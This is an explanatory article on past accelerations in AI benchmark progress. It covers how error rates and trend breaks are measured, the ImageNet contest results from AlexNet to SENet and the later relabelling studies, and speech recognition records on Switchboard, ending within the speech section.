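# Earlier episodes of apparent AI acceleration and what followed them

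## What an acceleration is and how it is measured

An acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) is a rise in the rate at which AI systems improve on some measure. Several times before 2022 the measured rate appeared to rise sharply, most clearly between about 2011 and 2017, when deep learning spread to image recognition, speech recognition and games. Several measures show another speedup from 2024 on, and the earlier ones are almost the only comparisons available for judging how long it may last. Usable records exist for seven earlier episodes: image classification, speech recognition, face recognition, board and video games, image generation, machine translation together with reading tests, and the amount of computation used to train a system.

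### Benchmarks, error rates and records

Researchers track AI progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, for example several thousand photographs and the correct label for each. Anyone can run a system on it and compare the result with earlier ones. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes the usual conventions: a defined prediction task with public data, separate test data that the system has not trained on, and a score that a program computes. These conventions took hold in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because speech recognition researchers had to answer a prominent critic and wanted numbers to show their funders.

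The simplest score is the error rate, the share of test items that a system gets wrong. The lowest error rate to date is the record, or "state of the art", and most claims about the speed of AI progress rest on a curve of these records over time. This curve can only improve or stay flat. More frequent releases produce more frequent records, which can look like faster progress. To guard against this, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, repeats its analysis with the records converted to daily values.

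Most benchmark record curves have few data points. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, only 51 percent of which have results at three or more dates. The paper sorts 1,079 curves with at least five entries by shape. Steady growth was the most common shape (460 curves), while 378 curves rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat before rising sharply. A sharp rise after a flat period is therefore ordinary on a single benchmark.

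Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, usually on graphics chips (GPUs). Before it, engineers in each field worked out by hand which features a system should look for, such as edges in a picture or frequency patterns in speech, and a fairly simple learning program sorted examples by those features. A deep network learns its own features from the data. These networks kept improving as developers added data and computing power, and much the same method worked in one field after another, so a sudden gain in one, most famously image recognition in 2012, soon led researchers elsewhere to try it. The gains came at different times in different fields. Ott and colleagues see intense activity in image classification from 2013, while the largest relative gains on language tests cluster around 2018 and 2019.

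### The same record on three scales

Suppose the best error rate on a benchmark is 40, 36, 18, 9, 4.5 and 4 percent in six successive years. There are at least three reasonable ways to state each year's gain.

| Year | Error rate | Fall in percentage points | Halvings of the error rate | Rise in items per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | | |
| 2 | 36% | 4 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 18% | 18 | 1 | 2.8 |
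| 4 | 9% | 9 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.5 | 1 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 4% | 0.5 | 0.17 | 2.8 |

In percentage points, the third year brings a big gain and every later gain is smaller, so the burst seems to fade immediately. Measured in halvings of the error rate (the base-2 logarithm of the old rate divided by the new one), the pace is steady for three years and drops only in the last. The halving time, or how long the best error rate takes to fall by half, goes from 6.6 years to one year and then back up to 5.9. Measured by the number of items a system handles per error, progress speeds up every year until the sixth.

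The blogger srconstantin once concluded that image recognition was slowing down because the yearly gains in percent accuracy were shrinking, but later withdrew the claim. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so its curve has to flatten however fast the remaining errors disappear. When results on several image benchmarks were replotted as the negative logarithm of the error rate, they rose in a roughly straight line.

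Counting halvings of the error rate is the better default for comparing speeds at different error levels, but it means treating a drop from 40 to 20 percent as equal to a drop from 4 to 2. Items per error can matter more to a user. If one mistake ruins a job with many steps, a system with half the error rate gets through roughly twice as many steps before it fails.

### Faulty answer keys and saturation

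Counting halvings of the error rate also misleads when the test itself contains mistakes. If a system's true error rate halves every year, from 8 percent to 4, 2 and 1 percent, but the answer key wrongly marks correct answers as errors on a fixed 2 percent of items, the measured error rates are 10, 6, 4 and 3 percent. The measured yearly gains are then 0.74, 0.58 and 0.42 halvings, which would look like a slowdown even though the true error rate kept halving.

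Two points is a realistic figure. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then checked flagged items by showing each one to five people. They estimate that at least 3.3 percent of labels are wrong on average, ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for quick sketches. They also found that larger models reproduce the wrong labels more often than smaller ones do, because the training data contains similar mistakes. A model's measured error rate can therefore fall below the share of wrong labels, so subtracting a constant corrects for them only roughly.

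The problem persists in tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that scores often level off around 90 to 95 percent, after which researchers attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move on. In samples from fifteen older benchmarks, they inspected every question that at least one of several leading models had missed, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so faulty questions had caused 77 percent of the apparent failures. They caused 48 percent on GSM8K, another arithmetic set, and only 5 percent on high-school mathematics, so their contribution to a plateau has to be checked for each test.

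A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer shows progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if chance alone could explain the differences between the top systems and their scores are close to the highest level the test allows. If the top systems score about the same but far below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better method may still end.

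Benchmark scores are less precise than their reported decimals imply. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* items is roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), about one percentage point for a score of 90 percent on 1,000 items. A lead of 92 over 90 percent on such a test could be luck if the two scores vary independently. Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious version of this formula and rate 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated. That count probably includes some benchmarks where scores have stalled below the true ceiling, because the researchers use the best score so far as a stand-in for that ceiling.

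### One-off jump or faster trend

A one-off jump is a sudden gain after which progress returns to its earlier rate. A faster trend is a lasting rise in the rate itself. The two lead to very different forecasts. In the invented series, the error rate falls by a tenth in the second year and by half in the third, to 18 percent. If the third year was a one-off jump, the next three error rates should be about 16, 15 and 13 percent. If it began a trend of yearly halvings, they should be about 9, 4.5 and 2.3 percent.

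At the end of the third year the two cases are identical, and the fourth year may not distinguish them. A result of 12 or 13 percent would fit a jump followed by a good year about as well as a faster trend with a weak year. A jump may also take two years to spread through a field, as teams copy the new method and tune it. The record would then run 40, 36, 25.5, 18 and then 16, and for two years it would match a trend that halves every two years. A change can also combine a jump with a faster trend afterwards.

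### Years of progress at the earlier rate

One way to measure a jump is by how long the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. AI Impacts, a research group that collected cases of abrupt technological advances, gives an example in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. It now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed puts the measure 95 years ahead of the old trend. The group calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years ahead and large if it is at least a hundred.

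Expressing the result in years makes very different fields comparable, but the number of years still depends on the scale used. In the third year of the invented series, the benchmark is 3.5 years ahead of trend in percentage points, 5.6 years ahead in halvings and 9 years ahead in items per error. Real data show the same dependence. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the 2012 jump in image recognition, when AlexNet was the winning system, at 3, 4 or 6 years on the corresponding scales.

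The method's other weakness is that a short record makes the old rate unreliable, and that calculation used only two earlier years. If the invented second-year result had been 38 percent instead of 36, the old rate would have been 2 points a year, and the same 18 percent in year three would count as 9 years ahead in percentage points rather than 3.5. AI Impacts therefore marks a jump as robust only where a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. The group keeps the old rate after one surprising result and generally starts a new, faster trend only after two in a row.

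### Fitting a break in a trend line

With more data, an analyst can use a fitting procedure to look for the change. The procedure fits one straight line to the records, with time on one axis and a suitable score, such as the logarithm of the error rate, on the other. It then fits two lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying many dates for the break and keeping the one that gives the smallest sum of squared differences between the lines and the records. Two lines never fit worse than one, so the comparison has to penalize the more flexible model. Analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each additional parameter, and accept the break only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

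Two lines that must meet have no term for a jump, and a jump can pass for a steeper slope. Researchers in medicine and education use a fuller equation, which van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, write as

*y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*X* + β₃*tX* + error,

where *t* is time counted from the break and *X* is 0 before it and 1 after it. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ the jump and β₃ the change in slope. The equation needs at least two dates on each side. With exactly two it passes through all four points, whatever they are, and nothing remains to test it against.

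Large samples at each date do not solve this problem. Van Leeuwen and colleagues applied the method to Dutch pupils' mathematics scores around the COVID-19 school closures, with at least 30,000 pupils at each date but only three dates after the first closure. The basic equation gave a change in slope of −7.3, but the estimate became +24.8 when they allowed for children learning more slowly as they get older. Similarly, an annual AI contest may test systems on many thousands of items, but it adds only one point a year to the trend.

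Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, worked out how many points are needed when the date of the break is known. Series of 10 points gave unreliable estimates throughout. With 20 points and moderate correlation between neighbouring errors, the method had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent jump or a 50 percent change in slope. With 50 points, it had the same chance of detecting a 25 percent jump or a 15 percent change in slope. In a short record, a jump is therefore easier to establish than the faster trend that forecasters most want to know about.

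In AI the date of the break is usually unknown as well, and a method that searches for it will often find a break in noise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested their own detector on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. When they simulated a doubling of the pace with moderate noise, the detector found it within two to three months. They recommend using the detector to prompt closer study.

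The estimated date of a break can be uncertain even when the break is real. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a series from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The post refits the break thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at the start of 2023 or before. That range is wide enough to change which invention gets credit for the acceleration. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be gradual, in which case they have no single date.

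A stricter check is to fit competing curves to the early part of a record and see which best predicts the later part. Epoch AI did this with eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. However, the test had little statistical power to detect a change on a benchmark with only about a year of results before the suspected break.

### What can follow a speedup

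A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case of the same kind will go. Its value depends on how the cases were chosen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts searched for abrupt cases, so the list shows that large jumps happen but can't be used to estimate how often. The seven AI episodes have the same limit. People remember them because something sped up, so they can only help answer the narrower question of what tends to follow a speedup.

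When a field speeds up from 0.15 error halvings a year to one, four outcomes are possible. The faster pace may last, with errors halving every year for as long as this can be measured. Progress may settle into a steady trend slower than the burst, at perhaps 0.4 halvings a year. The pace may fall back to 0.15 or below. Or progress may continue on a harder test or in a different quantity, such as cost, after the first test saturates or researchers lose interest in it.

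Fading is easy to confuse with a move to another measure. The last year of the invented series, with 0.17 halvings, looks like fading. But if the answer key is wrong on 3 percent of items, the true error rate fell from about 1.5 to 1 percent that year, which is 0.58 halvings. Only a cleaner or harder test could show that gain.

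## Image classification on ImageNet, 2010 to 2017 and after

The best-known of the seven speedups happened on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, a group of mostly university researchers ran a yearly contest on part of it, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). The winner's error rate fell from 28.2 to 2.25 percent, mostly between 2011 and 2015, as contestants switched to deep learning.

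### The rules of the contest

The organizers gave every team about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes, which ranged from strawberries to individual breeds of dog. Teams then ran their systems on at least 100,000 new images and submitted the answers to a server, which compared them with labels the organizers kept secret. Each photograph had one official label even if it showed several objects, so a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that systems were allowed five guesses per image for this reason. The top-5 error is the share of images on which all five guesses were wrong, while the top-1 error counts only the first guess.

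Chance hardly affects scores on a test this large. The 99.9 percent confidence interval for the 2012 winner's 16.4 percent error rate runs from 16.0 to 16.8 percent. Changes to the test are a bigger problem for comparing the early results. The organizers changed 321 of the classes in 2011 and 90 more in 2012, so the 2010, 2011 and 2012 results come from slightly different tests. The classification data stayed the same after that.

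### How AlexNet worked

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features. The 2011 system, from Xerox, summarized small patches of each image with fixed formulas, compressed the result, and trained a simple classifier for each class. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, that learned its features from the pixels. It got 16.4 percent of the images wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which still used hand-designed features.

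AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides 96 small filters of adjustable weights, each covering 11 by 11 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the layer needs far fewer weights than one that connects every pixel to every unit. The network sets negative values to zero, and after some layers it keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Four more convolutional layers each detect patterns in the previous layer's output. Three fully connected layers then convert the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 classes, and the five most probable classes are the system's guesses.

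The network's weights started at random values. The program processed 128 images at a time, compared the network's probabilities with the correct labels, and adjusted all 60 million weights slightly in the direction that reduced the error. The team made about 90 passes through the training set, which took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards.

Convolutional networks were decades old by then. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the earlier disappointments with deep networks down to too little labelled data and far too little computation. They also needed several techniques to make a network of this size trainable:

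- Setting negative values to zero, in place of the S-shaped functions then in common use, made a small test network learn six times faster.
- Random crops and mirror images multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar to one another.
- A method called dropout switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each step, which kept units from relying on particular partners.

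Removing either the crops or dropout made the network fit its training images too closely and do worse on new ones. A smaller version, with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher. The team expected further gains from faster graphics chips and larger datasets alone.

Some papers give AlexNet's 2012 error as 15.3 percent instead of 16.4. A single network had an error of 18.2 percent, and averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4. The team then added two networks that had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images at the time, and the average of all seven reached 15.3 percent. The winning figures for other years come from systems that used only the supplied images, so 16.4 is the right number for the series. Using 15.3 would make the 2012 gain look about 15 percent larger, measured in halvings of the error,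 and the 2013 gain smaller.

### The winning errors

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Halvings since the previous contest | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 0.13 | Hand-designed features, compressed |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 0.65 | Convolutional network with 8 layers |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.49 | Several tuned convolutional networks, averaged |
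| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 0.80 | Deeper network, 22 layers |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 0.91 | Residual connections, up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.26 | Combination of existing network designs |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.41 | Reweighting of each layer's outputs |

If each contest counts as one year, the error's halving time was about 7.8 years from 2010 to 2011, 1.4 years from 2011 to 2015 and 3 years from 2015 to 2017. The last figure is a little too high, because only 19 months separated the December 2015 contest from the July 2017 one. Over those 19 months, the halving time was about 2.4 years, so the error was still falling three times as fast as before AlexNet.

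The fastest year of progress came after AlexNet's. If AlexNet had been a one-off jump and progress had then returned to its 2010–11 rate, the 2015 winner's error would have been about 12.6 percent instead of 3.57 percent. The faster pace lasted four years, and sustaining it took several more inventions.

In 2013 most teams copied AlexNet's approach, and the winner averaged several such networks after tuning their layout. The next gain came from deeper networks. GoogLeNet, built at Google, ran filters of different sizes side by side and put compressing layers between them, so that it could be deeper and wider with little extra computation. The runner-up to GoogLeNet, from Oxford, used up to 19 layers and reached an error rate of 7.3 percent.

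Adding more layers then stopped helping. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one had the higher top-1 error, 28.5 against 27.9 percent. It also did worse on its own training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. In principle a deeper network can always match a shallower one, since the extra layers could pass their input on unchanged, but the training procedure did not find that solution. The paper introduced a shortcut that adds the input *x* of a small group of layers to the group's output, giving *F*(*x*) + *x*. The layers then have to learn only the change *F*(*x*), and training can make them pass the input on unchanged by driving their weights towards zero. With these residual connections, the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.0 percent and networks of 152 layers became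 trainable.

The last winner made a smaller change. Each filter in a layer produces a map of the image, called a channel. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, averaged each channel over the whole image, fed the averages through a small network, and multiplied each channel by the resulting weight between 0 and 1, so that the channels that matter for that image count for more. In a 50-layer ResNet, this added 0.26 percent to the computation and brought the accuracy close to that of a 101-layer ResNet, which needs about twice as much computation.

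Results published between contests show that the gains came less evenly than the table suggests. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced a way to keep each layer's inputs in a steady range during training and reported 4.82 percent error that February, so about half of the year's gain came before ResNet. A year later, two months after the ResNet paper, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reported 3.08 percent on the hidden test. The 2016 winner improved on that by less than a tenth of a point, so progress almost stopped for several months before SENet.

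The challenge also drew more entries after 2012. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, count 29 entries in 2012, 157 in 2015, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017, the final year. Some of the speedup therefore reflects the additional researchers AlexNet attracted, and researchers in neighbouring fields such as face recognition soon adopted the same networks. Effort alone does not explain the pace, though, since 2016 had the most entries but the smallest gain of any year after 2011.

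### How far ahead of its time AlexNet was

AI Impacts calculated that AlexNet was 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the previous trend, depending on the scale used to measure progress. None of these leads counts as a substantial jump. The 4-year figure measures progress in halvings of the error rate. The previous contest had brought 0.13 halvings and AlexNet brought 0.65, which is five years of progress in one year, or a lead of four years.

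That earlier rate comes from only two contests, which used different classes. Krizhevsky and colleagues' paper allows a check using the same classes, because the organizers released the labels for the 2010 test images. On those images, the best error was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.7 percent in work published in 2011, while a single AlexNet reached 17.0 percent. At that pace, the network was about 3.5 years early, which agrees well with AI Impacts' estimate.

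The result changes if the old rate includes 2012. In that year's contest, the best system with hand-designed features had an error of 26.2 percent, no better than the 2011 winner. The older methods had therefore cut error only from 28.2 to 26.2 percent in two years, a rate that puts AlexNet nearly 13 years ahead of them. The record before AlexNet is too short to rule out either 4 or 13 years. The three contests after 2012 are firmer evidence, and they added more than three times as many halvings of the error rate as AlexNet had.

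### The human score of 5.1 percent

Many accounts say that computers overtook people on ImageNet in 2015, based on a human error rate of 5.1 percent that comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. The annotator who scored 5.1 percent practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about one a minute. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 images was 6.8 percent. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0 percent, twice GoogLeNet's on that sample.

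About half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right class in the list. The first annotator had most trouble with closely related animals, since the test included more than 120 kinds of dog. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photo filters. The score thus measures how well a person has memorized an unusual list as well as how well they see. Two people together would have done better, since at least one annotator was right on all but 2.4 percent of the 204 images that both had labelled.

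The first annotator's 5.1 percent error rate also came from a sample of 1,500 images, which leaves a margin of about 1.1 points either way. *Batch Normalization* reported 4.82 percent, which was not reliably better, but ResNet's 3.57 percent was. ResNet beat one well-practised person at this task, and there is no evidence in the record that 5.1 percent was a natural limit at which progress should have slowed.

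### The record since 2017

After the last contest, researchers mostly reported top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. AlexNet's top-1 error was 37.5 percent on the 2010 test images. NASNet, a Google network of 2017, had an error of 17.3 percent on the validation images, and CoCa, a Google model of 2022, had an error of 9.0 percent. The error's halving time was about 4.5 years from AlexNet to NASNet and 5.3 years from NASNet to CoCa. Over these long spans, top-1 error fell only a little more slowly after the contest than during it.

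But the later gains relied on more data. Li, Cheng and Gu note in *StableTTA* (2026) that models above 85 percent accuracy were often trained on outside collections of 14 million or even 300 million images. Networks trained only on the contest's own images have barely passed that level. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 percent, against 85.4 and 85.5 percent for the best earlier networks in its comparison.

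Since 2022 the overall record has hardly changed. Codesota's *Vision task router* (2026), a page that ranks models by benchmark score, still listed CoCa first in April 2026 and called the benchmark saturated. Models still set new records on related measures. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 percent for a network in which only the final layer is trained on ImageNet, the best result so far by that method. Some published figures are near 96 percent, but they come from an easier task. Li and colleagues gave their system images in groups of 16, of which on average 92 percent belonged to the same class, so the other images in a group were a strong clue to each image's class.

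### New labels and new test images

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether years of tuning on the same images had produced systems that were good at those images and little else. They collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, using the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were a little harder and that the progress was real.

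Their test set copied the original labelling method, so it could not be used to check whether models had learned the quirks of the labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation images more carefully and allowed several correct answers per image. The newest models' gains were much smaller on these labels than on the original labels. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models. Nearly half were not mistakes, though about 40 percent were plainly wrong to a human reviewer.

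The most recent study is *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, leaving out most of the animals that only experts can tell apart. About 38 percent of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 4 percent showed nothing from the listed classes. For a further 9.6 percent, the new labels did not include the original one. That is close to the total error rate of the best model tested, EVA-02, which was 90.1 percent accurate on the old labels.

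EVA-02 did not do much better on the corrected labels, scoring 90.0 percent. It had learned from training labels with the same kinds of faults and often reproduced them. On nearly 6 percent of the images, its answer was right by the original label but wrong by the corrected one. In the study's breakdown by type of image, about two thirds of its errors on the corrected labels were on images whose original label was wrong. Where the two labels agreed, its error rate was only 3.6 percent. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that depends less on ImageNet's training labels, scored 76.4 percent on the original labels and 82.4 percent on the corrected ones.

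The plateau in top-1 accuracy since 2022 is therefore mostly due to the test. A model that recognized objects better than EVA-02 would lose points wherever it disagreed with a wrong label, and researchers had little reason to pursue the remaining points.

### Whether the field slowed after 2015

The slowdown between 2015 and 2017 is a separate case, because a system with five guesses can often include the official label along with a better one. Russakovsky and colleagues judged only 5 of their 1,500 images (0.3 percent) to be mislabeled. The first annotator got another 12 images (0.8 percent) wrong because they showed many objects and it was unclear which one the label referred to. The table treats both shares as unavoidable error and subtracts them from the winning error rates, and it uses the actual contest dates.

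| Share of unavoidable errors | Halving time, 2011–15 | Halving time, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.3% | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.1% | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |

Ambiguous images could explain most of the slowdown, while wrong labels alone explain little of it. The 1.1 percent figure is probably too high, because a network can learn from a million examples which object the labellers tended to pick.

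The contest's localization task required systems to name an object and draw a box around it. The winning error was 9 percent in 2015, high enough for faulty labels to matter less, and fell to 6.2 percent by 2017. Its halving time rose from 1.8 years before 2015 to 2.9 years after, about the same slowdown as in the unadjusted classification record. So progress in the field probably did slow, and faulty labels made the slowdown on classification look somewhat worse. Two contests are too few to separate these effects more precisely.

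### The falling cost of the same accuracy

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation a given result takes, which accuracy records omit. They retrained published networks and recorded the least computation any of them needed to match AlexNet. That amount had fallen 44-fold since 2012, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, cheaper hardware at the pace of Moore's law, a doubling of computation per dollar every two years, would have cut the cost 11-fold on top of the gain from better methods.

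The computation needed to train a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50, which dates from 2015, halved every 17 months. Efficiency kept improving at nearly the same rate after the contest errors had begun to fall more slowly. Trained networks also took less computation to run. After five years, one design matched AlexNet's accuracy with an eighteenth of the computation per image. These estimates rest on few data points and count only the final training run, not the many trial runs needed to find a good design. They also don't include AlexNet's own contribution in making such accuracy possible.

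In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet results and estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. The 95 percent interval, from 4 to 25 months, includes OpenAI's figure. They also divided the gains in accuracy among computation, data and algorithms, crediting each factor with its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, algorithms contributed about as much as the growth in training compute, so roughly half of the progress on ImageNet depended on developers using more computation for each new model.

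## Speech recognition from the 1990s to "human parity" and after

Speech recognition has a much longer test record than image classification. Deep learning reached the field in 2011, a year before AlexNet, but test results go back to the 1990s and include an earlier period of fast progress and a slow decade. Measured in halvings of the error rate, progress in the late 1990s was almost as fast as in the years after 2011.

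### Word error rate and the Switchboard test

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "call me after lunch on Friday" and the system writes "call me after the lunch Friday", it has added "the" and missed "on". That makes two errors in six words, or 33 percent. Every error counts the same, whether or not it changes the meaning. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), the speech researcher Awni Hannun gives the example of "let's meet up Tuesday", where writing "today" for "Tuesday" changes the meaning but dropping "up" does not.

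The standard test has long been Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that Texas Instruments recorded with money from ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) gives its size as about 2,430 conversations, 240 hours and 3 million words, from more than 500 speakers of American English. The callers were strangers discussing a set topic. They hesitated, corrected themselves and slurred their words, which made the calls much harder to transcribe than dictation. According to *Learning string edit distance*, systems in the summer of 1996 had an error rate above 45 percent on Switchboard but below 5 percent on speech read aloud.

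Most records since 2000 were set on a single test that NIST, the US standards institute, ran that year. Its Switchboard part contains 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. A second part, CallHome, is similar in size and contains calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually.

### Fast, slow, fast and slow again

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists the main results up to 2015. The later results come from *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) and *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

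| Period | Best error rate | Halving time | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 4.3 years | No |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 11.6 years | No |
| 2004–2011 | Stayed at about 15% | Hardly any progress | Unclear |
| 2011–2015 | About 15% to 8.0% | 4.4 years | Starting level approximate |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 3.1 years | Yes |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 16 years | Yes |

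The halving times are in whole calendar years. The 2011 level is a rough estimate based on the "mid-2000s plateau of around 15%" that Xiong and colleagues describe.

Government tests drove the progress of the 1990s. DARPA paid for recordings and NIST scored every team on the same material. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) recount in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that the tasks grew harder in steps, from small vocabularies to newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone calls. Makhoul and Schwartz (1994) report in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* that error rates had already fallen more than fivefold in the previous decade, which means they halved at least every 4.3 years on average. They credit better statistical models, shared recordings and standard tests.

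The slowdown after 2000 is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 2004 recordings were harder for machines. The IBM system in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) had an error rate of 7.7 percent on the 2004 test and 5.5 percent on the 2000 test. If the same ratio held for the 2004 winner, its 15.2 percent would correspond to about 11 percent on the 2000 test, and the halving time for those four years would be 4.8 years instead of 11.6. That estimate is probably too generous to the 2004 system, since several early neural networks still had error rates of 12 to 14 percent on the 2000 test. Even so, the slow period may have started later than 2000. From 2005 on, the tests in NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* series covered only meetings, so teams had less reason to keep working on telephone speech.

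### What neural networks replaced

A speech recognizer of the 1990s summarized the frequencies in the sound every 10 milliseconds. It had a small statistical model, called a hidden Markov model, for each speech sound in each context of neighbouring sounds. Makhoul and Schwartz describe a typical one with three states, corresponding roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state had a probability of producing any slice of audio, and probabilities of repeating or moving to another state. Multiplying these probabilities along a path through the states gave the probability that the model would produce the recording that way. A search program then looked for the most probable sequence of words, using a separate language model that estimated which words tend to follow one another.

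By the 2000s, most systems calculated the probability of each slice of audio with Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves. Deep networks replaced this component first. Saon and colleagues trace the change to a 2011 paper by Frank Seide and others at Microsoft, which showed large gains on Switchboard. The network takes several slices at once (11 in IBM's case) and estimates how likely each state is. The search needs the reverse, the probability of the audio given the state, which follows from Bayes' rule:

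*p*(audio | state) = *p*(state | audio) × *p*(audio) / *p*(state).

Since *p*(audio) is the same for every state, the program only has to divide the network's output by how common the state is. A laboratory could therefore swap in a network and keep the rest of its system. Saon and colleagues suspect that networks did better partly because all states share layers. Gaussian mixtures needed separate data for each state. IBM had seen no gain from using more than about 10,000 states with them, but its networks used 32,000.

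Researchers then used neural networks in the other components of speech recognition systems. Earlier language models mostly counted short word sequences, whereas a recurrent network can use everything said so far. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft used recurrent language models to cut the errors of their best single acoustic network by 23 percent. Methods from image recognition also helped. IBM adopted residual networks, the design that had won the 2015 ImageNet contest, and spent about 80 days training one. By 2021, Tüske and colleagues were using networks that convert sound directly into text, without hidden Markov models.

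In 2015, Saon and colleagues predicted that machines would match human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade, most likely with several orders of magnitude more training data. They put human error at about 4 percent. IBM came close to that figure six years later, but with about the same 2,000 hours of transcribed calls.

### The near stop after 2017

Systems already made few errors on Switchboard by 2017, which makes the later slowdown look worse than it was. On CallHome, the word error rate of IBM's best systems fell from 14.1 percent in 2015 to 10.3 percent in 2017 and 6.8 percent in 2021. At the 2015–2017 pace, the error rate would halve every 4.4 years, and at the 2017–2021 pace this rose only to 6.7 years.

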